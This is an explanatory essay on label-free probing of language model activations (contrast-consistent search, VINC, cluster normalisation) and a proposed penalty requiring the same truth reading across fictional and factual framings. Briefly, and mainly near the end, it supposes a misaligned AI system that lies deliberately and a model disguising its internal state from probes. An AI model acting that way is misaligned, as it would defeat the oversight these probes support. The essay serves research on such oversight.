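# Requiring the same truth reading across fictional and factual framings, without labels

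## How label-free methods search for what a model knows

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It may repeat a popular misconception even when its internal state distinguishes the misconception from the fact. One line of research in AI safety therefore tries to read the answer from that internal state instead of the output. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) use "knowledge" to mean the real-world information that a model's weights encode, and their argument does not depend on the model believing anything in the human sense.

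Label-free (or unsupervised) methods search for what a model knows without using statements that people have marked true or false. They look for something inside the network that behaves like truth, in that it classifies a statement's denial as false whenever it classifies the statement as true. But a language model also represents what is true in a story and what a character believes, and these representations follow the same rule. One proposed remedy also requires a statement to get the same reading in every framing, whether the surrounding text presents it as fact, story, supposition or a character's speech. It is an open question whether this requirement excludes these other representations or only moves the ambiguity elsewhere.

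### Why do without labels

The usual way to find a property inside a network is to collect examples, have people label which ones have the property, and fit a small classifier to the labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) worried that a model that imitates human writing picks up human mistakes, and that a model rewarded for text people rate highly may produce errors the raters cannot see. A classifier fitted to the same people's labels has the same problem.

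*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) includes a task of deciding which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators labeled 60% of the test pairs correctly, but only 53.8% of the pairs meant to serve as examples for the model. When the examples had correct labels, the model reached 80% accuracy. So the model had the ability, but prompting it with the annotators' labels did not bring all of it out.

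Even correct labels can mislead. If the training set contains only statements that people judge correctly, "true" and "people think it true" receive identical labels, and the classifier may learn either. The two differ only on questions beyond human competence, which are the ones we want the classifier for. Farquhar and colleagues add that nobody has a well-defined procedure for establishing what the model knows, as opposed to what we know or think it knows. For Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, the advantage of working without labels is that the method need not assume that the model's truth values agree with human ones.

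### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

When a model processes a text, each layer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers called activations. In Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, the list has 8,192 entries. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from these numbers. Probes are usually linear, which means they multiply each number by a weight, add the results and a constant, and map the total to a value between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function, the sigmoid. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a text lies. Researchers call a direction a feature when position along it corresponds to some property of the text.

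An ordinary probe learns its weights from labels. A contrast pair offers a substitute. Take the question "Are cats mammals?" and complete it once with each of its two opposite answers:

- "Are cats mammals? Yes"
- "Are cats mammals? No"

Nobody tells the probe which completion is right. It has only the information that exactly one of them is.

### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels, using only pairs of texts that answer the same question "Yes" and "No". For each question, they run both texts through the model and record the activations $\phi(x_i^+)$ for the "Yes" text and $\phi(x_i^-)$ for the "No" text, usually at the last token.

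The two texts of a pair differ in two respects. They end in different words, and one is true while the other is false. The difference in the final word is large and of no interest, so CCS normalises each half separately, subtracting from every "Yes" activation the mean $\mu^+$ of all the "Yes" activations, and doing the same on the "No" side:

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

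After this the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts no longer form two separate clusters. The probe then assigns each text a number, $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b)$, where $\theta$ holds the weights, $b$ is the constant and $\sigma$ the sigmoid. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to make the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[\,p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\,\right]^2$$

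$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{\,p(x_i^+),\; p(x_i^-)\,\}^2$$

The consistency term is zero when the two numbers sum to one. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a consistency loss of 0.01 and a confidence loss of 0.04. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything is useless but has a consistency loss of zero, so the confidence term is needed to penalize it, which it does by 0.25. The confidence term is not enough alone, because it is zero for a probe that gives 0 to both texts, whereas the consistency term penalizes that probe by 1.

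To answer a question, CCS calculates the average $\tfrac12[\,p(x_i^+) + (1 - p(x_i^-))\,]$, which is 0.85 in the example, and checks whether it exceeds 0.5. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment scored better against the known answers, so this step used labels. They also describe a way to choose without labels. If two statements land at opposite ends, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The end where the joined statement lands is the "false" end.

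Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) showed in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that, under the averaging rule, the average exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p(x_i^+) > p(x_i^-)$. Because the sigmoid is increasing, this is equivalent to $\theta^\top(\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)) > 0$. CCS therefore classifies a pair only by the difference between its two halves. Its outputs are also not probabilities in any useful sense. On one set of reading questions, a probe on a model's encoder gave more confident outputs than a probe on the same model's decoder, but the encoder probe was right 52.3% of the time and the decoder probe 97.8%.

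The confidence term does more than its inventors intended. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on statements about cities, where full CCS reached 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 70% with the consistency term alone, but was 98% with the confidence term alone. The consistency term still did badly on its own when they blocked the "0.5 to everything" solution by other means. They found that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary most, so it favours prominent features, even though a feature's prominence is not evidence that it represents truth.

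A simpler method drops the two-term loss. It takes the difference between the two halves of each pair and finds the top principal component across all pairs, which is the direction along which these differences vary most. It then answers each question by the sign of its difference along that direction. Burns and colleagues found this method nearly as accurate as CCS (70.1% against 71.2%).

Those averages cover ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2% after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. CCS also stayed accurate when a prefix of absurd answers made one model's output less accurate. These results were striking in 2022, because it was not obvious that a method without labels could do better than guessing. However, CCS did not prove dependable. When Schouten and Bloem repeated the training from 30 random starting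 points, it scored 100% every time on simple comparisons but averaged 71% on one textual inference dataset, with a standard deviation of 14 points. EleutherAI, a research group, also reports wide variation across runs, datasets and models, and built a successor from the principal-component variant.

CCS is now mainly of historical interest. Internal coherence maximization, the method of Wen and colleagues, works without reading activations. It searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, then fine-tunes the model on them. It matched training on correct labels on a test of common misconceptions and a test of school mathematics, and it also reached the 80% in the blog-post task. But it did no better than chance when the researchers secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, because nothing in the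 model's notion of a good poem singles out the sun. CCS is still worth understanding because it puts the assumption behind the whole approach, that consistency can pick out truth, into one short formula.

### One statement in four framings

The statement "spells can lift objects" may appear in a plain question, after the words "Suppose that magic works", or in a story about wizards whose narrator has just described a stone rising from the ground. A fortune-teller may also say it to a customer in a realist novel set in a world without magic. In each case, one can build a contrast pair by appending "Can spells lift objects? Yes" and "Can spells lift objects? No". The right answer depends on what one is asking about.

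| Framing | True of the real world? | True in the story or supposition? | Does the character believe it? | Default assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | no | does not arise | does not arise | no |
| Wizard story | no | yes | yes, if the character is a wizard | no |
| "Suppose that magic works" | no | yes | does not arise | no |
| Fortune-teller in a realist novel | no | no | yes, if she is sincere | no |

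The default assistant's answer, or the model's default belief, is the answer a chat model gives consistently, with no incentive to lie, when someone plainly asks its ordinary assistant persona the question. It agrees with world truth in every row, but the two can differ. An assistant may repeat a misconception, and in the blog-post task, commercial chat models that were asked directly fell short of what the underlying pretrained model could do. A probe can at best recover what the model takes to be true of the world, so a "world-truth feature" here means one that tracks this.

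"True in this story" is a framing-relative feature, because its reading of a statement changes with the surrounding text. It follows the same consistency rules as world truth. In a coherent story, a statement and its denial cannot both hold, and two statements joined by "and" hold only if each does. The beliefs of a reasonably consistent character also follow these rules. All of these are truth-like features, meaning that they obey the rules whether or not they track the real world. The trick with "and" for finding the "true" end works equally well on any of them.

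Fry and colleagues' observation about differences shows why normal CCS offers no protection here. Both halves of a pair share the same story, so whatever the story adds equally to both cancels in their difference. "True in this story" does not cancel, because it flips with the answer, as world truth does. If the training set contains only plain questions, the candidates will mostly agree, so no loss computed on it can distinguish them. Farquhar and colleagues proved more generally that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss.

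They also showed that it happens in practice. They took film reviews and added a line in which a character, Alice, calls the review positive or negative at random. The prompt introduces her as an expert whom everyone copies. CCS and two other label-free methods, applied to the activations of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, then predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's tone. The researchers concede that the probes may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched. That is a less likely explanation for a further experiment, in which Alice sorts texts by topic correctly, except that she always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies that she had not yet labelled, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. The probes differed from one another only in their random starting point.

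Newer methods still have this problem. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used political statements that each had one label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. Even when the prompt specified accuracy, nearly every method they tried sorted the statements by leaning. One of these methods was a probe with labels from an easier task, so a few clean labels don't solve the problem by themselves.

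### Why a text predictor represents all four

This matters mainly because training encourages models to represent more than world truth. Representing facts about the world helps a model predict encyclopaedias and textbooks. Representing whether spells work in the wizard story helps it predict the next sentence there. It can better predict the fortune-teller's next line if it represents what she believes, and her neighbour's reply if it represents what he believes. Farquhar and colleagues note that views associated with political groups, superstitions, cultures and famous people also help to predict text on the internet. Developers later train the model further to answer in one steady persona, the default assistant.

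Training on fiction changes what a model learns. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two small language models trained on two billion words each, one on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia and fiction. The model trained on fiction predicted Wikipedia slightly worse, and two of the five words on which it fell furthest behind were the first names "michelle" and "ronnie". It seems the model had come to organise its predictions around characters, but this is far from showing that it has a "true in this story" feature.

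*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. They used labels to train probes on five types of truth, including empirical truth ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level") and fictional truth ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). A probe trained on any one type also worked well on the others. Llama-3.3-70B thus has directions along which both of these statements count as true, and a probe that finds such a direction is not strictly measuring truth about the world. However, the statements were presented without any surrounding story, so the result applies to well-known fiction the model learned in training, not to a new story in its prompt.

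Researchers disagree on how to label sentences about fictional things. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) puts statements about fictional medicines and invented languages in a separate class, neither true nor false, because they refer to nothing in the real world, even if they appeared in the model's training data. Someone training a probe with labels decides how to classify these statements, whereas with a label-free method the classification depends on whichever feature is most prominent.

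Several readings can also be present at once. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts into the system prompt (the standing instructions) of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. When the unmodified model went along with such a fact, it nearly always named the prompt as its source. The researchers also decoded the model's middle layers into words while it processed text that took the fact for granted, and terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared well above their usual level. Going along with the fact had not erased the model's record that it was false. If that holds more widely, models keep a world-truth feature under a fictional framing, and the difficulty is getting a probe to select it over other readings. Burns and colleagues had already listed additional consistency constraints among the obvious ways to improve CCS.

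## What it means to require the same answer in fiction and in fact

One such constraint puts the same question in different contexts and increases the loss when the probe's readings differ. For example, "Can spells lift objects?" appears alone, after a page of a wizard story, and in the middle of a role-play. A feature that tracks "true in this story" should then have a higher loss than one that tracks truth in the real world.

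### The condition as a loss

Suppose we put each of $n$ questions into each of $F$ framings. Question $i$ in framing $f$ gives a contrast pair, $x_{i,f}^+$ and $x_{i,f}^-$, whose two texts share the framing and differ only in the final answer. Because the framing is shared, a probe cannot use it to tell the two texts apart. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that several earlier lie-detection probes were trained on datasets in which the system prompt alone predicted whether an answer was honest, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The paper fixes this by placing true and false answers under the same persona prompt, and a contrast pair within one framing has the same protection by construction.

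The averaging rule of CCS gives one reading of each question in each framing:

$$r_{i,f} = \tfrac12\left[\,p(x_{i,f}^+) + 1 - p(x_{i,f}^-)\,\right]$$

A reading near 1 means "yes" and a reading near 0 means "no". The full loss is

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{f=1}^{F}\left[L_{\text{consistency}}(i,f) + L_{\text{confidence}}(i,f)\right] + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{f<g}\left(r_{i,f} - r_{i,g}\right)^2$$

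The first part is the CCS loss, which rewards consistency and confidence within each framing. It doesn't connect the framings, so a probe can give "yes" for the plain question and "no" for the story without a penalty. The second part is the invariance penalty, which squares the difference between the two readings for every question and every pair of framings $f$ and $g$. The weight $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much disagreement between framings counts relative to the CCS loss.

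The penalty uses the averaged reading because a framing may shift both halves of a pair together. Suppose a role-play prompt raises the probe's output by 0.1 on every text. The "Yes" text goes from 0.7 to 0.8 and the "No" text from 0.2 to 0.3, but the averaged reading stays at 0.75, so there is nothing to penalize. A penalty on the "Yes" texts alone would have counted this shift as a disagreement.

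The penalty would be useless on its own, because it is zero for any probe that outputs "yes" for every input or 0.5 for every input.

### A toy example

This hypothetical example uses four statements: Paris is in France; the Earth is round; spells can lift objects; people use only 10% of their brains. The first two are true and the last two are false. There are three framings: a plain question, a wizard story, and a role-play in which the model speaks as someone who believes the Earth is flat. We assume that the wizard's world is like ours apart from magic and that the flat-earther has no other unusual beliefs. Each box gives a feature's readings of the four statements in the order listed above.

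| Feature | Plain | Wizard story | Flat-earther role-play | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World truth | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Truth in the framing | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4λ |
| Truth, reversed in the role-play only | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 8λ |
| Common belief | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| "True in the wizard story", read everywhere | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
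| Truth reversed everywhere | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |

A probe can bring the CCS part of the loss to zero with any of the six features, by giving each "Yes" text the number in the table and each "No" text one minus that number. Without the penalty, therefore, all six features minimize the loss equally well.

The penalty rules out two of them. Truth in the framing gives "the Earth is round" the readings 1, 1 and 0. Two of the three pairs of framings disagree, which adds 2 to the sum, and the spells add another 2. Truth reversed in the role-play disagrees on all four statements and adds 8. This third row describes a real kind of feature, though it looks contrived. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival, so "the answer the task prescribes" is the truth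 with the ally and the reversed truth with the rival.

The other four rows survive. Common belief survives because what most people think about their brains doesn't change when someone starts telling a story about wizards. "True in the wizard story" also survives if the probe applies the rules of that one world to every text. A model is unlikely to have such a feature for a story it first sees in the prompt, but more likely to have one for a famous fictional world it learned in training. Truth reversed everywhere survives because the loss still doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues' procedure with "and" can correct that last case, but it can't remove the other two.

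The table has twelve boxes for individual readings (four statements in three framings), and each can hold 0 or 1, so there are $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ possible labelings. A labeling with no penalty repeats its first column in the other two, so the four plain readings determine the rest, which leaves $2^4 = 16$ labelings. Normalisation rules out the two that give all four statements the same answer, because it makes the differences between the "Yes" and "No" halves average zero over the questions, so they cannot all point the same way. The remaining 14 form seven pairs of mirror images.

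In general the condition cuts $2^{nF}$ labelings to $2^n$. Adding a fourth framing to the example would raise the starting number to 65,536 but still leave 16 labelings. More framings can rule out a feature that happened to agree across the first three, but they cannot separate two features that depend on the question alone. A general theorem about CCS covers every such feature. The count is also a poor guide to how likely the probe is to go wrong, because a model will not represent all 16 labelings as directions. It may represent two or three, and the outcome then depends on which ones.

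### Choosing the weight

At $\lambda = 0$ the method is ordinary CCS on a mixture of framings. If the model has a direction that gives exactly the same confident readings in every framing, any positive $\lambda$ is enough, because the total loss along that direction is zero. Real features fit this description only approximately.

Suppose that the model's world-truth feature weakens in fiction. For a true statement, the probe reads 0.9 in the plain question, 0.7 in the story and 0.6 in the role-play, and for a false one, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. Truth in the framing gives readings of 0 and 1. Suppose also that the probe's weights have a size limit. Without one, training could scale them up until every reading was close to 0 or 1. If the outputs in each pair sum to one, the losses over the twelve boxes are as follows.

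| Probe | CCS part | Penalty | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World truth, fading in fiction | 1.04 | 0.56λ | 1.10 | 1.60 | 3.84 |
| Truth in the framing | 0 | 4λ | 0.40 | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| 0.5 for everything | 3 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Among these three, truth in the framing scores best when the weight is below about 0.3, world truth scores best between there and 3.5, and the useless probe scores best above 3.5. Some signs of a badly chosen weight are visible without labels. Readings clustered around 0.5 suggest that the weight is too high, and a penalty that stays large suggests that it is too low.

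No choice of $\lambda$ helps against a competing feature that is sharper and also ignores the framing. If common belief reads exactly 0 or 1 in all three framings, its total is zero at every $\lambda$, which is lower than the total for the fading world-truth feature. The condition favours whatever is most stable under a change of framing, and a popular misconception may be more stable than a fact that the model represents only weakly while playing a role.

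### What normalising can remove

A simpler way to make framings agree is to normalise the activations separately in each one. Burns and colleagues did this for different wordings. They used between 8 and 13 prompt templates per dataset, trained the probe on all of them together and normalised each template independently. Their loss had no term linking the templates. Even so, the accuracy of CCS varied less across templates than that of the models' own answers, with an average standard deviation of 3.2 points against 6.1.

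It is easy to see what this step does for framings. Let $d_{i,f}$ be the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations for question $i$ in framing $f$, measured along the probe's direction. Split it into three parts:

$$d_{i,f} = s_i + c_f + e_{i,f}$$

Here $s_i$ depends only on the question, $c_f$ is a shift that framing $f$ adds to every question, and $e_{i,f}$ is a change that the framing makes to that particular question. Normalising within a framing subtracts the average over its questions:

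$$d_{i,f} - \bar d_f = (s_i - \bar s) + (e_{i,f} - \bar e_f)$$

Subtracting the average removes the shift $c_f$, because the average contains it too. The changes to particular questions remain unless they are all equal, in which case they are part of $c_f$.

Suppose world truth gives the four toy statements the values 1, 1, −1, −1. A story whose style makes every "yes" slightly more likely might add 0.5 to each, giving 1.5, 1.5, −0.5, −0.5. Subtracting the average, 0.5, restores the original values. If a story instead makes spells work, the values are 1, 1, 1, −1. The average is again 0.5, but subtracting it gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −1.5. The statement about spells is still on the "yes" side, so only the penalty can act against this feature.

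The subtraction also moves Paris from 1 to 0.5, although nothing in the story concerns Paris, and the penalty may count part of that movement as disagreement. The error is negligible when there are hundreds of questions and the story affects only a handful, but it would be serious if the story changed half of them.

### Cluster normalisation

Normalising by framing requires knowing what the framings are. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, find the groups automatically. They average the activations of the two texts in each pair, which cancels most of what depends on the answer and keeps what the texts share. A clustering algorithm that needs no preset number of groups then sorts these averages. They normalise the activations of the "Yes" and "No" texts separately within each group, then train CCS or the principal-component method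 on the normalised activations.

Their test case was a film-review dataset in which half the prompts end with one random word, such as "banana", and half with another, such as "shed". Both prompts in a contrast pair contain the same word, so its effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other, unless the model represents a combination, such as "the answer is positive and the word is banana", along a separate direction. In that case, each word shifts the difference between the paired prompts by a different amount. Subtracting the dataset average leaves half the gap between the two shifts, positive for one word and negative for the other, and a probe can satisfy CCS by detecting that sign. Normalising within a group that contains only one of the words removes the shift, because it is constant there.

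On Mistral-7B, cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS on these prompts from 0.53 to 0.77 and the accuracy of the principal-component method from 0.51 to 0.81. A probe trained with labels reached 0.94. In the earlier experiment in which Alice gives her opinion of each review, cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.56 to 0.77 but barely changed that of the principal-component method (0.68 to 0.69). Alice's opinion was a weaker distraction in these models than the original experiment had suggested. The researchers also tried three models on the topic-sorting task and could not reproduce the original finding.

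This works for Alice because, among the reviews she calls positive, agreeing with her always means answering "positive", so her influence on the group is one constant shift. In a story, agreeing with the flat-earther means answering "yes" for Paris and "no" for the round Earth, so the story's influence is not constant. In their derivation, Laurito and colleagues keep the terms in which a distracting feature combines with truth, since removing them might remove truth as well. A story that changes the truth of some statements produces such terms.

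They tested this limit directly on statements that play on common misconceptions. One prompt asked plainly whether an answer was true, another asked for a literal and careful judgement, and the third attributed the careful answers to a Professor Smith. CCS scored 0.66, 0.73 and 0.76 on the three prompts. With cluster normalisation it scored 0.65, 0.74 and 0.76, while a labelled probe scored 0.81 on each. They concluded that the method does not separate what a model knows from what it simulates someone else knowing. However, they trained a separate probe for each prompt, so the experiment does not show what a penalty across prompts would have done.

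### VINC, a reward for invariance across paraphrases

The nearest published relative of the invariance penalty is the successor to CCS that EleutherAI built, called VINC, for variance, invariance and negative covariance. In place of several framings, it uses $k$ paraphrases of each statement and of its negation. It searches for a direction $w$ of length one that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

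$$w^\top\left[\alpha A_{\text{conf}} + \beta A_{\text{inv}} + \gamma A_{\text{cons}}\right]w$$

$$A_{\text{conf}} = \mathrm{Cov}(\bar X^+) + \mathrm{Cov}(\bar X^-)$$

$$A_{\text{inv}} = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\mathrm{Cov}(X_i^+) + \mathrm{Cov}(X_i^-)\right]$$

$$A_{\text{cons}} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\bar X^+,\bar X^-) - \mathrm{Cov}(\bar X^-,\bar X^+)$$

The matrix $X_i^+$ holds the activations for the $k$ paraphrases of statement $i$, and $X_i^-$ those for its negation. The matrices $\bar X^+$ and $\bar X^-$ hold one average per statement. Since $w^\top \mathrm{Cov}(X)\, w$ is the variance of the data along $w$, the first term rewards directions along which different statements lie far apart. The invariance term subtracts the spread among paraphrases of the same statement. The consistency term is large when a statement lies high along $w$ and its negation low. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$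 and $\gamma$ are zero or more.

If $\alpha = \gamma$ and $\beta = 0$, this is the principal-component method applied to the averages, because the variance of a difference equals the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. A version called VINC-S adds a fourth matrix, which uses any available labels to reward directions that separate the average true statement from the average false one.

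The expression in square brackets is a symmetric matrix, so the best $w$ is its eigenvector with the most positive eigenvalue. A computer can find this eigenvector directly, without the random starting points that made CCS's results vary. EleutherAI used labelled examples to choose which end of the direction means "true".

For any $k$ numbers, the sum of the squared differences over all pairs is $k^2$ times their variance. (For the readings 1, 1 and 0, the variance is 2/9 and the sum is 2.) The invariance penalty $A_{\text{inv}}$ therefore penalizes nearly the same thing as VINC, but across framings instead of paraphrases. However, VINC measures positions along $w$, while the penalty compares outputs of a sigmoid. VINC also treats the "Yes" and "No" texts separately, so a shift common to both would count against a direction. EleutherAI dealt with such shifts in advance by erasing the linear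 information about which paraphrase a text uses.

Replacing paraphrases with framings changes what the term can exclude. EleutherAI compares paraphrasing to altering a photograph while keeping its subject recognisable, a common technique for training image classifiers. A paraphrase of "spells can lift objects" inside the wizard story is still true in the story, so the paraphrase test does not exclude "true in this story" or a character's beliefs.

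EleutherAI described the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful. It tested VINC-S on models from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), which had been fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. EleutherAI trained probes on easier questions in truthful contexts, marked with the name "Alice", and tested them on harder questions in Bob's contexts. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.611 for the principal-component baseline and 0.63 for the difference between the average true and average false activations, which needs labels. The group wrote only that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful". The variance term mattered more, which surprised the group because it had regarded that term as unprincipled.

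This is weak evidence about framings. The invariance term covered only rewordings and did not require a question to get the same reading under Alice and Bob, although switching between the names resembles a change of framing. The term also had little room to improve results in the better layers. Mallen and colleagues had found that ordinary linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually carry over from the truthful contexts to the untruthful ones. At the layer their selection rule picks, nearly all of EleutherAI's settings that included the variance term did well. EleutherAI thinks paraphrase invariance is worth trying again on more capable models. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package for this kind of research, with VINC as its default probe.

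### Fiction and fact in one loss

No published label-free method appears to have used fictional framings in its loss. Researchers have discussed the condition in general terms but have approximated it only with labelled probes.

Within a few months of CCS's appearance, Hänni, Laurito and colleagues proposed the general idea in a list of possible extensions, *Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*. They suggested a loss term that makes the probe's values agree across different promptings of the same item, on the grounds that truth should not depend on the prompting. They also worried that CCS might recover the beliefs of a simulated agent. To investigate that problem, they proposed getting the model to write as North Korean state news, using labels to find its representation of what is true according to that source, and comparing the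 result with what CCS finds. They did not suggest using the loss term to keep CCS from recovering a simulated agent's beliefs.

Labelled probes come closer. Jayabahu trained them on the ally and rival contexts together, so truth and the prescribed answer differ in the training data, but the method needs the correct answer in both contexts. Training in a single context is unlikely to be enough. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared probes for the same task under different prompts. On simple factual questions, it found that adding an instruction to judge correctness could make the learned direction almost perpendicular to the original one in the early and middle layers. A third direction might still work under both prompts, but training a probe on only one of them does nothing to favor that direction.

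Anyone who builds the label-free version must also decide what counts as the same statement in two framings. Hänni's *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape* (2023) describes a general method of writing down the relations that a concept must satisfy, turning them into a loss and searching the model for a feature that fits. He notes that sentences beginning "Suppose that" cause trouble for this method. "Suppose that magic works. Then spells can lift objects" may express a claim about spells conditional on magic working, a claim that magic works and spells can lift objects, or a claim that the first implies the second. On the last reading, the whole sentence is arguably true of the real world. A probe that answers "yes" to it may be tracking real-world truth correctly, but the invariance penalty would count that answer as an error. Adding "in the real world" to the question would avoid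 the confusion, but it would also indicate to the model which reading to use, so agreement between framings would be weaker evidence that the probe had found a feature that does not depend on framing.

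## The view that added constraints can isolate the model's beliefs

The invariance penalty does not rule out a feature that tracks common belief. Collin Burns, first author of the CCS paper, argued in December 2022 that further label-free conditions could rule out such features. He did not expect any single condition to be enough, so the plan was to keep adding properties that truth has until only one feature inside the model had all of them.

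Burns had in mind future language models that know things people don't. Suppose a model trained on dated news articles becomes good enough to predict next year's news. Human raters cannot judge whether its predictions are right, since they don't know next year's news. Burns assumed that the model does not try to disguise its internal state, and everything below depends on that assumption.

### Four hypotheses

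The argument rests on four hypotheses:

1. The model consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features.
2. Researchers can find and list all of them.
3. One of them is the model's own belief about whether a statement is true.
4. Researchers can pick that one out without labels.

A model probably has few truth-like features, because most would rarely help it predict text. Computing whether a statement is true, or whether people would think it true, often helps. Computing whether Bill Gates in particular would think so seldom does, unless the prompt mentions him. Burns guessed that one to three bits of information would be enough to single out the right feature, which means choosing among two to eight candidates. Even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, did not seem very different to him.

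He suggested listing the candidates by running CCS once, then searching for another direction that also has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. This could miss world truth if the search found common belief first, because the two can be correlated. In the toy example of four statements, the values are 1, 1, 0, 0 for world truth and 1, 1, 0, 1 for common belief, which gives a correlation of about 0.58. The search would need to allow some correlation, or use questions on which the two disagree more often.

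Burns argues that the model's own belief is on the list. He imagines a prompt made up of very hard questions, each followed by its correct answer, where the model knows enough to answer them but no human does. A good predictor should continue the series with more correct answers. To do that, it has to represent whether an answer is correct, just as it represents the tone of a review to predict the next sentence. He put the probability that future models will represent truth in this way at roughly 75 to 80%, but most of that came from cases where a suitable prompt or a change in training brings it about.

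He was less confident about the models of 2022, which he guessed had only a feature for what a human would say. If so, experiments on those models could show that a label-free method finds something truth-like, but not that it finds the model's beliefs rather than human opinion. He also worried that a model's knowledge might have no connection to sentences. The game-playing program MuZero is superhuman at its games, but none of its concepts are tied to words.

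The sharpest objection was to the small-number hypothesis. One critic imagined a model in which each of $d$ facts has its own axis in activation space, with the statement at +1 and its denial at −1. Any choice of a plus or minus sign for each axis gives a direction that puts every statement opposite its denial, so there are $2^d$ truth-like directions. The critic thought this arrangement unlikely but expected something similar, with facts grouped by, for example, which political party believes them. Another participant answered that a network cannot compute exponentially many features, because its number of parameters limits how many it can have. They can both be right, because a network may use only a few truth-like features in its computations while many more directions satisfy the CCS loss. CCS does not check whether the network uses the direction it finds. The invariance penalty would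 not rule out the extra directions if every fact keeps its axis in every framing, because all $2^d$ directions would then have a penalty of zero.

The same critic suggested a way to use many candidate features without knowing which one is the model's belief. If any consistent, prominent feature separates a doubtful input from a set of obviously good inputs, the input is treated as bad. This would catch everything that the model's own belief classifies as bad, but it would also raise false alarms whenever the feature for common belief, or some other candidate, classifies a good input as bad. That may be acceptable for a safety check, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know the answer to a question.

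### The hard-question test

Suppose the search has returned two features, one for what a human would say and one for what the model believes, and nobody knows which is which. Burns proposed comparing them on questions that the model can answer but no human can. On these questions, the human-opinion feature should be close to 0.5, because people have no view, and the belief feature should be close to 0 or 1.

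One way to put this into numbers is to take $m$ such questions and measure how far the readings $r_j$ lie from 0.5 on average:

$$C = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|\,r_j - \tfrac12\,\right|$$

A feature with values of 0.52, 0.47 and 0.50 on three questions scores about 0.02. One with values of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.91 scores about 0.45, so we would keep the second. We can compute these scores without knowing the correct answers. But reversing a feature doesn't change its score, so we still need the procedure with "and" to find out which end means "true".

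A commenter objected that a simulated human could be confident and wrong, for example after being deceived or missing a subtle fact. Burns replied that the researchers choose the questions and can use only those on which people plainly have no opinion. The commenter accepted that this might work. Farquhar and colleagues raise the more serious difficulty that a model may simulate agents whose knowledge is not limited to what humans know.

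Burns separately considered one such agent, a misaligned AI system, meaning one whose goals conflict with ours. A model might represent what such a system would say, and that feature could be just as confident as the model's belief. Burns gave only a rough sketch of how to tell the two apart. If they are the two candidates, the system lies exactly where they disagree. Burns supposed that lying has to be deliberate, so the internal representations behind the lies should contain information about when they occur. One could try to predict the disagreements from each candidate's representations, and the candidate that makes them easier to predict would be the one representing the system's statements.

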